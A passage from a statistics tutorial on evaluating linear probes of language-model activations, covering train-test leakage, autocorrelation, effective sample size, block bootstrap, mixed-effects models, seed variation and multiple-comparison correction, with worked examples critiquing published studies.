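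Related items cause two separate problems. If they are split between the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising test items that resemble its training items. This is called leakage, and it distorts the score itself. The second problem is a standard error that is too small, which can happen even without leakage. For example, a researcher might test her probe on 50 entirely new conversations and get a valid accuracy estimate of 80%, but then calculate the standard error as if the 5,000 turns in those conversations were independent.

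### How leakage changes a score

Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations of ten turns each and labels each conversation by tossing a coin, so no probe can predict the labels of new conversations better than chance. She then puts a random 80% of the turns in the training set and the rest in the test set. Almost every test turn now comes from a conversation that also has turns in the training set. If each conversation has its own topic, the activations probably reveal which conversation a turn belongs to, so the probe can memorise each conversation's label and score far above 50%. If she had put all the turns of each conversation in the same set, the same probe would score about 50%.

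This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with conversations in place of words. Researchers can run it on their real data to check whether their planned split leaks.

Leakage can also lower a score. If "Lima is in Peru" is in the training set and "Lima is in Norway" is in the test set, a probe that has learned to associate Lima with truth will get the test statement wrong.

Leakage can mislead a whole line of research, as an example from neuroscience shows. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined studies that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. This method resembles probing, but the predicted property is the activity at a point in a reader's brain. In the paper's main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and a scanner recorded their brain activity after each sentence. Earlier studies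 had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. Scans taken close together in time tend to be similar whatever the sentences say, so a model could predict a test scan from its neighbours in the training set.

To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of predictors that contained no information about language. They gave each sentence its own dimension, then blurred the values within each passage, so only sentences from the same passage had overlapping vectors. Under random splits, these predictors beat GPT2-XL, the language model that had done best on this dataset. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

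The random splits even reversed the ranking of the layers. With random splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best, but when Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together, the middle layers did best. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A probing study that uses a random split to locate a property in the network could make the same mistake.

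Keeping each passage within one side of the split did not remove every shortcut. An untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity, but sentence length and position alone predicted it better. Every passage has a first and a last sentence, so a probe can learn about position from the training passages and use it on the test passages. Probe results therefore need a good baseline even when the split is clean.

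### Splitting by group

To prevent leakage, the researcher first lists everything that items might share, such as a conversation, fact, article or author. She then groups related items and assigns each whole group to either the training or the test set. If one item shares a fact with a second, and the second shares a source with a third, all three belong in the same group. She must also keep groups whole when she splits the training data to choose a layer or penalty, because leakage at that stage would favour the settings that let the probe memorise best.

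Statements can be grouped in more than one way, such as by city and by template. Suppose a researcher writes statements about 200 cities in five templates each, 1,000 in all. If she splits only by city, every template will appear in both the training and test sets. That is fine if her claim covers only these templates. If it is broader, she can train on 160 cities in four templates (640 statements) and test on the other 40 cities in the fifth template (40 statements). She leaves out the remaining 320 statements because each shares either its city or its template with the training set. She can test every statement once by repeating this for all 25 combinations of five city groups and five templates.

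### Autocorrelation grows with depth

Even with clean splits, researchers still have to work out how much evidence the test items provide. For neighbouring tokens, this depends on how quickly activations change along a text.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this with the autocorrelation of activations, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. For each layer, they subtracted the mean activation and rescaled the result so that its average squared length was 1. Write φ_t for the rescaled activation at token t. The autocorrelation at a distance of τ tokens is

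c(τ) = average over texts of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

where T is a reference position, usually the last token, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The value is 1 at distance zero and close to 0 if the two activations are unrelated.

They applied this to five models, two from the Gemma family and one each from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation at any distance, although the pattern was noisier in Pythia-160M. The autocorrelation faded within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, while in the deepest layers it fell to a plateau that lasted for the whole text.

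Much of the difference between layers comes from the plateau rather than from slower decay in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the plateau is an offset shared by all tokens of a text, and that it disappears when they subtract each text's average activation. The remaining total autocorrelation grows only through the first half of the network and then roughly levels off.

They attribute the growth to features that stay active for longer in deeper layers. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break each activation into a few active components, many of which people can interpret. They defined a feature's persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, average persistence correlated with total autocorrelation at 0.86, or 0.94 after they removed each text's average.

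Any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers, so this is weak evidence by itself. Two other experiments strengthen it. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones, but stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 when Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' positions within each text. Deeper features therefore don't last longer just because they are active more often. In the five models, removing one persistent feature from the activations reduced the autocorrelation within its active stretch by 3% to 13%, compared with at most 0.7% for a feature that was active but not persistent.

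If different tokens' activations are more alike in deeper layers, the same tokens probably provide less independent evidence there. A test that ignores this dependence would then exaggerate significance more at layer 25 than at layer 2, and p-values from the two layers would not be comparable even for the same texts. This is an inference, since Cagnetta and Acevedo did not test probes for significance. Their measure also combines all directions in the activations, while a linear probe uses only one. A topic probe's scores may barely change from token to token at any layer where the probe works, while a part-of-speech probe's scores may change with every word. Researchers should therefore measure the autocorrelation of their own probe's scores at each layer.

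### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. It has a simple formula for a first-order process, in which each value is r times the previous one plus fresh noise. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of r, values two steps apart r², values three steps apart r³, and so on. In a long series, each value has two neighbours at every distance, one on each side, so the variance of the average of n values is about

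(s²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (s²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

where s² is the variance of a single value. For independent values it would be s²/n. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) applies this formula to conversations. In its example, a researcher measures a property of 200 turns and finds a correlation of 0.15 with a yes-or-no label. The usual test gives t = 0.15 × √(198/0.9775) = 2.13 and p = 0.034. But the property has an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one turn to the next, so n_eff = 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22. With 22 in place of 200, t falls to 0.68 and p rises to about 0.5.

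The example is too pessimistic for most labels, because the formula describes the precision of an average, while Schessl applies it to a correlation between two series. To estimate a correlation, the researcher multiplies each turn's measurement by its label (after subtracting the means) and averages the products. If the two series are unrelated, the autocorrelation of the products at any distance is the product of the two series' autocorrelations. When both are first-order processes, with r_x for the measurement and r_y for the label, the formula becomes

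n_eff = n × (1 − r_x r_y)/(1 + r_x r_y)

Schessl's version corresponds to r_y = 1, a label that almost never changes. The table applies the new formula to his example.

| Autocorrelation of the label | Effective observations out of 200 | p-value for a correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 123 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.33 |
| Close to 1 | 22 | 0.50 |

If the label has an autocorrelation of 0.3, the result is still not significant, but the researcher's effective sample size falls by about 40% instead of 90%. If each label is independent of the last, it doesn't fall at all. With independent random labels, the ordinary test has a false-positive rate of about 5%, because the correlation between any fixed series and those labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, however smooth the series is. Schessl is therefore wrong to claim that the rate would be about 70% for his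 most autocorrelated measurements.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The first-order formula can also greatly overstate the amount of evidence. It assumes that the correlation between two values fades to zero as they get further apart, but the plateau in deep layers means that it may not. If every pair of items in a group of m has the same correlation ρ, each item is correlated with m − 1 others, and the effective sample size is

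n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a probe's scores on a 500-token text have a correlation of 0.55 between neighbouring tokens, falling to a plateau of 0.1 between distant ones. The first-order formula gives 500 × 0.45/1.55, or about 145 effective observations. But if the text is used as evidence about texts in general, the plateau alone limits it to 500/(1 + 499 × 0.1), or about 10. Adding texts helps much more than lengthening this one, because n_eff per text can never exceed 1/ρ = 10, where ρ is the plateau correlation.

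The same formula applies to items that share a template, a fact or a source. Even a small correlation matters when the group is large. If 1,000 statements share a template and the correlation between them is just 0.01, they count as about 91 independent statements.

The first-order formula also assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the autocorrelation of activations differed between early and late positions in two language models. They also found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. Even 500 unrelated vectors would reproduce some of that variance, but these results suggest that a single autocorrelation value for neighbouring tokens is a poor summary of the dependence.

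The formula therefore works best as a quick warning. For the final analysis, methods that keep whole texts or conversations together are safer because the researcher doesn't need to know how the dependence fades.

### What a correction did to 81 associations

Schessl tested how much such methods matter on 202 real conversations (11,639 pairs of messages) between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. He computed 66 measurements for each pair, such as how much the meaning of the text had changed since the previous turn. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, labelled each pair for three properties, including whether the chatbot's response was manipulative. The measurements came from the text rather than from probes, so the results show how dependence can affect a turn-level analysis but not how often it misleads probe studies.

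The autocorrelation of the measurements ranged from 0.06 for changes between turns to 0.93 for running totals, so the effective sample size by the first-order formula ranged from about 10,400 down to 435. When Schessl treated all pairs as independent, 81 associations between a measurement and a label were significant after correction for the number of tests. Only 47 of these passed both a test based on the first-order formula and a bootstrap over whole conversations, and the other 42% failed at least one.

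His abstract also reports failure rates of 14% for measurements with little memory and 33% for the rest. These rates cover only the label for manipulative responses, for which 27 of 44 associations survived. They exclude two families of measurements in which 8 of 13 associations failed, so both are below the label's overall failure rate of 39%. Autocorrelation alone is a poor guide to which findings will survive, although the numbers within families are tiny. All three associations for measurements averaged over 20 turns survived despite an autocorrelation of 0.91, while both for a compression-based measurement failed despite an autocorrelation of only 0.11.

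An association that fails the correction may still be real but too weak for the data to establish. Schessl ran the analysis on 152 of the conversations and tried to replicate the findings on the other 50. Of the associations that had passed the correction, 25 of 44 replicated, compared with 9 of the 30 that had failed it. This suggests that the correction is informative, but also that some of the associations that failed it were real, because only about 5% of spurious findings should pass the second test. The correction could also be too lenient, because it treats conversations as independent when they came from only five people, and two conversations with the same person may have a lot in common.

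Schessl's data also show the effect of smoothing, which matters for probes because researchers often average probe scores over several tokens or turns. Smoothing his strongest measurement doubled its correlation with the label from 0.08 to 0.16, but raised its autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the smoothed correlation was 0.142 to 0.178, while the one based on the first-order formula was 0.118 to 0.202, more than twice as wide. The smoothed measurement was still useful, but its interval had to account for the higher autocorrelation.

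Few researchers correct for this dependence. Schessl surveyed 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report statistics on individual turns of conversations with language models, and 26 of them did not address dependence over time.

### Resampling and permuting whole conversations

The simplest remedy is to reduce each group to a single number. If each conversation has one label, the researcher can average the probe's scores over its turns and analyse one value per conversation. The sample size is then clearly the number of conversations, but the averages can't answer questions about changes within a conversation.

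The block bootstrap is more general. To get a standard error for a trained probe's accuracy, the researcher uses the bootstrap as before but draws whole conversations instead of single turns. From k test conversations, she draws k with replacement and keeps every turn of each one, so each resample preserves the dependence between turns in the same conversation. To compare two probes, she should score both on the same resampled conversations and record the difference each time. If she also retrains the probe in each resample, she must split the conversations into training and test sets before drawing from each, because otherwise copies of the same conversation can end up in both.

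This method needs a reasonable number of groups. For a simple average with k groups, the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k. The error is negligible with 100 conversations, but with five the standard error is about 11% too small. Five groups may also miss unusual cases.

Permutation tests need a similar change. If each conversation has one label, the researcher shuffles the labels between conversations, retrains the probe with whole conversations kept together, and computes the p-value with the same Monte Carlo formula as before. The number of conversations limits how small the p-value can be. With ten conversations, five of each class, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below about 0.004. With six, three of each class, there are 20 ways, and the minimum is 0.05.

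If labels vary within conversations, shuffling them turn by turn gives the wrong null. It destroys the labels' autocorrelation, so strong correlations arise by chance less often in the shuffled data than in the real data. One of Schessl's checks has this problem. He found 1,408 significant associations within individual conversations, compared with about 540 after shuffling the labels within each conversation. The real data may contain more associations than chance would produce, but the ratio of 2.6 probably overstates the excess.

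A better method is to swap whole label sequences between conversations of the same length, which keeps the labels in order and at their original turn numbers. Rotating a sequence within its own conversation, by moving the last few labels to the front, also preserves most of the autocorrelation, but it shifts the labels to different turns. If both the probe's scores and the labels tend to rise during a conversation, that shared trend alone may produce a significant result in a rotation test.

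### A mixed-effects model for turns

A mixed-effects model accounts for trends and groups in a single equation. It combines fixed effects, the quantities the researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which let groups such as conversations differ from each other. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used one in *Don't Ask* to study whether language models' ratings of their own emotional states agree with probes for those states.

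Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model had a ten-turn conversation on each of the same 100 topics, with another language model playing the user. Probes measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each response, Martorell and Bianchi also asked the model to rate each of these states from 0 to 9 in a separate question. They removed every question and answer before asking the next question or continuing the conversation, so that one rating could not influence another.

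Averaging the probe's score over all tokens in each response reduced thousands of dependent tokens to one number per turn, but the turns were still dependent. The probe's scores at the start of two consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50 when no rating question came between them. If the correlation halves with each further turn, one model's 1,000 responses provide roughly as much information about an average score as 385 independent responses, or about 180 if the correlation stays at 0.50 throughout each conversation.

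For each state, their equation for the rating that model m gave at turn t of its conversation on topic k was

rating = β₀ + β₁ log t + β₂ z + u + v log t + w + ε

The first three terms are the fixed effects, with separate values for each model. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the average drift over the conversation. β₂, the main quantity of interest, is the change in the rating when the probe's standardised score z rises by one standard deviation. The next three terms are random effects. Each conversation has its own level u and rate of drift v, and each topic has a level w that all eight models share. The last term, ε, is the remaining noise in each turn.

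The drift terms matter because two series that both change over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Here the ratings rose on average for all four states, while the probe's scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Without β₁, these opposite trends would have pulled the estimated associations down, whether or not a high score at a given turn went with a high rating. Martorell and Bianchi used the logarithm of the turn number because it fitted better than a straight line.

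After these adjustments, the ratings were weakly related to the probe's scores before the question. Averaged over the models, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. The association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those 13 the probe explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings.

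Reading the probe after the question, at the token where the model starts its answer, gave much stronger associations. They rose to between 0.09 and 0.33 and were positive and significant in 19 combinations, where the probe explained 13.6% of the variance. But the question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its value at the start of the next ordinary response. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as much. So the ratings mostly reflect a state that asking has changed.

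Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the models use this information. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for the state being rated than to the other three probes in only 9 combinations, so the ratings were not very specific. Larger models did no better on this measure, and their ratings did not follow the probe's scores from before the question more closely. Martorell and Bianchi use their averages over the eight models only to make claims about those eight.

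For quantities outside the equation, such as the shift of 3.1 standard deviations, they used a block bootstrap over the 100 topics. Each time they drew a topic, they kept all ten turns of all eight models' conversations about it. This preserves the dependence between turns and also between models, since a sad topic could affect all the models.

The mixed-effects model gives each conversation its own level and trend, but it assumes that the remaining noise is independent from turn to turn and that β₂ is the same for every topic. If the link between score and rating differs between topics, the standard error of β₂ will be too small, and the model will also need a random slope for z by topic.

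β₂ also mixes two kinds of association. Ratings could change with the probe score from turn to turn within a conversation, or some conversations could have both higher ratings and higher scores throughout. A researcher can separate the two by replacing z with two variables, the conversation's average score and each turn's deviation from it. To test a claim that ratings track a changing state, the researcher would use the coefficient on the deviations.

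These choices could affect the weakest results. For wellbeing, the associations before the question ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 across models. An ordinary correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.03 with 1,000 independent turns but 0.10 with 100 independent conversations, so an association of 0.10 would be clearly significant with the 1,000 turns but not with the 100 conversations. The associations after the question are larger on average, and their advantage in explained variance also remained in the bootstrap over topics.

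## Measuring variation from probe training and small samples

Even when all test items are independent, a probe's score would change if a researcher trained the probe again or drew other items. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the experiment with several random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. One program may use that generator for several purposes, so two papers that both report "three seeds" can measure different kinds of variation.

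| What a new seed changes | What the spread of scores measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's starting weights or the order of its training examples | Luck in training the probe | Luck in which items are in the training and test sets |
| The split into training and test items | Luck in dividing up these particular items | Items outside the dataset |
| The items drawn from a larger collection | Luck in sampling items | Other collections and wordings |
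| Text that the subject model generates | Randomness in the model's output | Other questions |
| A fine-tuning run of the subject model | Luck in fine-tuning | The model's original training |

Readers sometimes have to infer from the results what a seed changed. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. For Gemma-2-2B, Zolfaghari repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. With the same seeds, a probe on the model before fine-tuning had AUROCs of 0.746, 0.720 and 0.724. Fine-tuning can't explain those differences, so the seed must also have changed the choice of questions, the split or the probe's training. In a control experiment, four results are identical for all three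 seeds to the last printed digit, so they probably come from one run, not three replications.

### A ranking that reversed between two seeds

Voita and Titov give an early example of probe-seed variation. They trained part-of-speech probes on the two contextual layers of ELMo with five seeds. With seed 1, the probe was right for 97.48% of words on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With seed 0, the figures were 97.38% and 97.48%, so which layer scored higher depended on the seed.

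The test set had 56,684 words. If the words were independent, the standard error of each accuracy would be √(0.975 × 0.025/56,684), or about 0.07 percentage points. Changing the seed changed the difference in accuracy between the layers by 0.27 percentage points. A researcher who used only one seed could therefore calculate a narrow confidence interval from the test words and still rank the layers in the wrong order.

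Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is an unreliable way to rank layers, but the results in their appendix suggest the problem is milder. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy at all ten probe sizes they tried, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Averaging accuracy over several runs would therefore probably have ranked the layers consistently too.

### Description length by online coding

Their alternative is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels, a measure called description length. In the online version, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a type of probe, a training procedure and a seed. They then go through the dataset in blocks:

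1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for the 45 parts of speech.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain.

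If t₁ is the number of items in the first block, the total is

description length = t₁ log₂ K − sum of log₂ p(correct label) over all later items

Sending a label takes about 0.01 bits if the probe gave it a 99% probability, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The sender doesn't have to transmit the probe, because the receiver can train an identical one. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, so a probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits to send most of the labels.

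The description length was 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2. The two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds. Across all ten probe sizes, layer 1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits and layer 2 from 107 to 116. Description length separates the layers better than accuracy does, partly because it uses the probe's probabilities instead of only counting right and wrong answers, and partly because it includes the early stages of learning, when the layers differ more.

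It therefore measures something somewhat different. Probes on two layers can be equally accurate after 950,000 training words even if the property is easier to learn from one of the layers. To know how well a finished monitor will work, a researcher still needs its accuracy or AUROC on new items, with an interval.

### Three seeds and 48 sentences

With a small test set, the choice of items can affect results as much as the seed, or far more. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses probes to predict which of two people a verb refers to. For example, John is the one leaving in "John promised Mary to leave", but Mary is in "John told Mary to leave". The dataset has 48 items in English, Chinese and German.

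Lu and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained a probe on 47 items, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every item had been the test item once. The splits are therefore the same for every seed, and only the probe's training can vary. It can vary a lot because each activation contains far more numbers than there are training items, so many different sets of weights fit the 47 items perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe's starting weights help determine which set the training reaches.

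The table gives the number of items the probe got right with each seed, for five of the seven models. The last two columns are recalculated from these counts.

| Model | Items right out of 48 | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Standard error from 48 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29, 23, 30 | 0.569 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31, 29, 35 | 0.660 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
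| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30, 30, 30 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45, 45, 43 | 0.924 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48, 47, 47 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

(Lu and colleagues report 0.064 for the first model because they divide the squared deviations by three. Dividing by two gives a better estimate of the spread over all possible seeds.)

With 48 items, the Llama result has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.76, which includes chance. The result looks perfectly stable across seeds, but every seed uses the same items, so comparing seeds can't measure this uncertainty. The items also come in 16 groups of translations, so they are not independent. When Lu and colleagues resampled whole groups, their 95% intervals for individual results were 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

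For Gemma-4 E4B Base, both sources matter. Averaging over three seeds reduces only the seed variance, so the standard error of the mean is roughly

√(0.079²/3 + 0.071²) = 0.085

The spread over seeds is also about what we would expect from three probes that each had an independent 0.57 chance of getting each item right. A researcher could test whether the probes learned anything in common by checking how often they agree on individual items.

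Variation between seeds affects Lu and colleagues' conclusion that, in all seven models, the probe does at least as well as the model's own output layer applied directly to the activations. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, both scored 0.604 with the seed in the main table, but the probe's best three-seed average is 0.569, which puts it below the output layer by less than two items. Their broader finding, that probes recover more than the models' answers show, is much safer for a model like Qwen3-0.6B Base, where the probe scored 0.938 and the model's answers scored 0.594. That gap is several times larger than the error from either probe training or the small sample.

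### Why near-perfect scores vary so little

The standard deviation of an accuracy is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy but only 0.10 at 99%. Scores near the maximum therefore vary little even if the probe changes considerably. The usual formula doesn't work for the Qwen3-14B probe that got 48 out of 48 right, because it gives a standard error of zero. An exact calculation shows that a probe with a true accuracy of 0.025^(1/48), or about 93%, would get all 48 right 2.5% of the time, so a perfect score on this test is compatible with an error rate of 7%.

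AUROC has a similar ceiling, because it stays at 1 as long as the two groups are perfectly separated, however far apart they are. Zolfaghari's probes on the fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B reached an AUROC of 1.000 with all three seeds. On exam questions from another dataset, they reached 0.995, 0.994 and 0.999. Zolfaghari takes the standard deviation of these three values, 0.0022, as evidence of stability. But the AUROCs for the original model were well below the ceiling, and their standard deviation was 0.014, about six times as large. The probes on the fine-tuned copies scored only 0.55 to 0.57 on reworded versions of the original questions.

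When AUROC is near its ceiling, log loss is more informative. Log loss is the average of −log p for the correct labels, and description length is the sum of the same quantity. Zolfaghari removed from the activations a direction that reflected fine-tuning in general rather than the difference between right and wrong answers. For Gemma-2-2B, this raised the probe's log loss by 23%, a change that could easily go unnoticed in AUROC.

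### T-tests over seeds and folds

Researchers often use a t-test to decide whether one method beats another across seeds. For each of K seeds, they take the difference between the two scores. If the average difference is D and the standard deviation of the differences is s, then

t = D/(s/√K)

The formula assumes that the K differences are independent, but the training sets from different splits of one dataset share most of their items. With random 80/20 splits, any two training sets have on average 80% of their items in common. In fivefold cross-validation, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets still share 75% of their items. A dataset that happens to favour one method will therefore favour that method in nearly every repeat.

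As with items in a group, a correlation of ρ between repeats raises the variance of their average from σ²/K to σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, where σ² is the variance of one difference. The observed s² will average only σ²(1 − ρ), because it can't include variation that all the repeats share. The Nadeau–Bengio correction approximates ρ by the fraction of the data in the test set, which leads to

corrected t = D/(s × √(1/K + n_test/n_train))

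For an invented example, let D and s both be 0.02, with 80/20 splits.

| Number of splits | Ordinary t | Corrected t | t needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.69 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.96 | 1.98 |

A researcher using the ordinary test can make almost any difference significant by splitting the same data more times. The corrected t levels off at 2.0 because more splits don't add items. The correction is only a rule of thumb, since the true correlation depends on the probe and the data. The correction is even less accurate for cross-validation folds.

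*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. It compared them with measures of the model's own uncertainty, such as the entropy of its next-token predictions, using paired t-tests over three seeds. Each seed changed the split, the assignment of questions to folds and the text generated for one of the uncertainty measures. All the main comparisons had p-values below 0.05 after correction for the number of tests.

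The corrected formula would probably not change these conclusions, because the differences are large. For Qwen2-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 and token entropy's was 0.52. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.02 over seeds, the ordinary t statistic would be 36 and the corrected one 27. The tests establish that the probe's advantage on these 817 questions about common misconceptions did not depend on a lucky split or lucky generated text.

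They can't show that the advantage holds for other kinds of questions, and it largely disappears on three other datasets. There, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". This reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple probe based on distances to the average correct and incorrect activations.

### How many examples a probe needs

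Training a probe and measuring its performance need different amounts of data, and training can take few examples. Cho and colleagues' distance-based probe on GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. They describe 0.69 as 90% of the AUROC with all the data, but chance is 0.5, so 25 examples gave only about 70% of the improvement over chance that all the data gave.

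Detecting a small difference between two probes takes many more test sentences than detecting a large one. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared probes for telling past tense from present. One used activations from BERT and the other GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word. The BERT probe was about three percentage points better. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew test sets of a given size and counted how often the difference was significant. With 1,024 test sentences, the difference was significant in fewer than 80% of draws, the usual target for statistical power, but 4,096 sentences were enough to reach that target. When the gap was about 13 points, 256 were enough.

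They used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. A rough formula for planning such a test, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, is

test items needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of items on which only one probe is right)/(difference in accuracy)²

If exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of items and their accuracies differ by 3.2 percentage points, this gives about 1,500 items, which agrees with the simulation. If the difference were half as large, she would need four times as many items.

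Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to choose the training set size from a small pilot study. They require a theoretical bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one to be at most half the gap in the pilot. For a linear probe on 768 numbers, the recommended size is about 384/gap², which is very sensitive to the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, five pilots of different sizes gave recommendations between 158,000 and 4.6 million training sentences, although about 16,000 were enough in the simulation.

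The bound also contains a mistake. Zhu and colleagues count the possible probes by multiplying the number of values one weight can take by the number of weights, when they should raise the first number to the power of the second. The correct count would make the recommendations about 350 times larger and useless in practice. The simulations don't depend on the bound, and they are the better guide.

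### Small numerical differences between computers

Even with the same seed and items, a score can change from one computer to another. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. The effect is larger with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant decimal digits. Lu and colleagues ran their models in 16-bit precision on one type of processor and warn that results may differ slightly on others when an item is nearly tied.

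How much this matters depends on the test. On a 48-item test, one flipped item changes accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, half of the probe's 4.2-point advantage over Gemma-4 E4B Base's own answers. AUROC on 100 true and 100 false statements compares 10,000 pairs, so changing it by 0.02 requires reversing 200 of them. A researcher can measure the effect by computing the activations on two kinds of processor and applying the same trained probe to both sets.

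### What to report

Any report of a probe score needs to give the size of the test set, an uncertainty interval over test items, the spread of scores across seeds, and what each seed changed.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) gives a good example of how to compute the interval. The paper tests probes for medical truth on 100 held-out facts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and uses a block bootstrap with 1,000 resamples that keeps both answers to a fact together. This interval reflects variation from the choice of test facts. To measure how much the choice of the 400 training facts matters, a researcher would also have to retrain the probe on other samples.

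With only three to five seeds, listing every score is better than giving a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the standard deviation estimated from three seeds.

For Gemma-4 E4B Base, a full report could read: "We ran leave-one-out tests on 48 items with three seeds, which changed only the probe's training. The probe got 29, 23 and 30 items right, for a mean accuracy of 0.57. The approximate 95% interval is 0.40 to 0.74, accounting for variation across items and seeds and assuming the items are independent."

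## Correcting for the search over layers, neurons and concepts

A probe study usually produces many scores, because a model has dozens of layers and thousands of neurons per layer. Researchers tend to report the scores that stand out, and the more scores they compute, the better the best one will look by chance.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) demonstrates this problem in neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A typical brain scan covers about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each one separately, so about 130 will pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. In the salmon, one cluster of voxels in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column appeared to respond to the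 photographs. Both disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. The paper averages the activations within each of 300 sentences from film reviews and finds each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. It then tests whether each component correlates with the sentence's sentiment. A map of layers and components shows "significant" cells, although the network has learned nothing. The paper deliberately applies no correction, and says these cells probably wouldn't survive one.

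In the same experiment, a probe on the random network predicts sentiment better than chance, probably from the words alone. This would also happen with new sentences, so it isn't luck, and correcting for the number of tests would not remove it. A researcher needs the random-network baseline to detect it. Correcting for the number of tests also doesn't address leakage or dependent items.

### Thirty-two layers at chance

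Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about truth. A researcher tests a probe at each layer on 100 statements, half of them true. Each accuracy then varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

(The exact figure is 77%, because a probe can only get a whole number of statements right. It needs 59 for p < 0.05, which happens 4.4% of the time.)

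The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should score about 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.05 = 0.60. Treated as a single test, 60 right out of 100 has a p-value of 0.03. A researcher who reported only this layer would seem to have found a weak but real signal.

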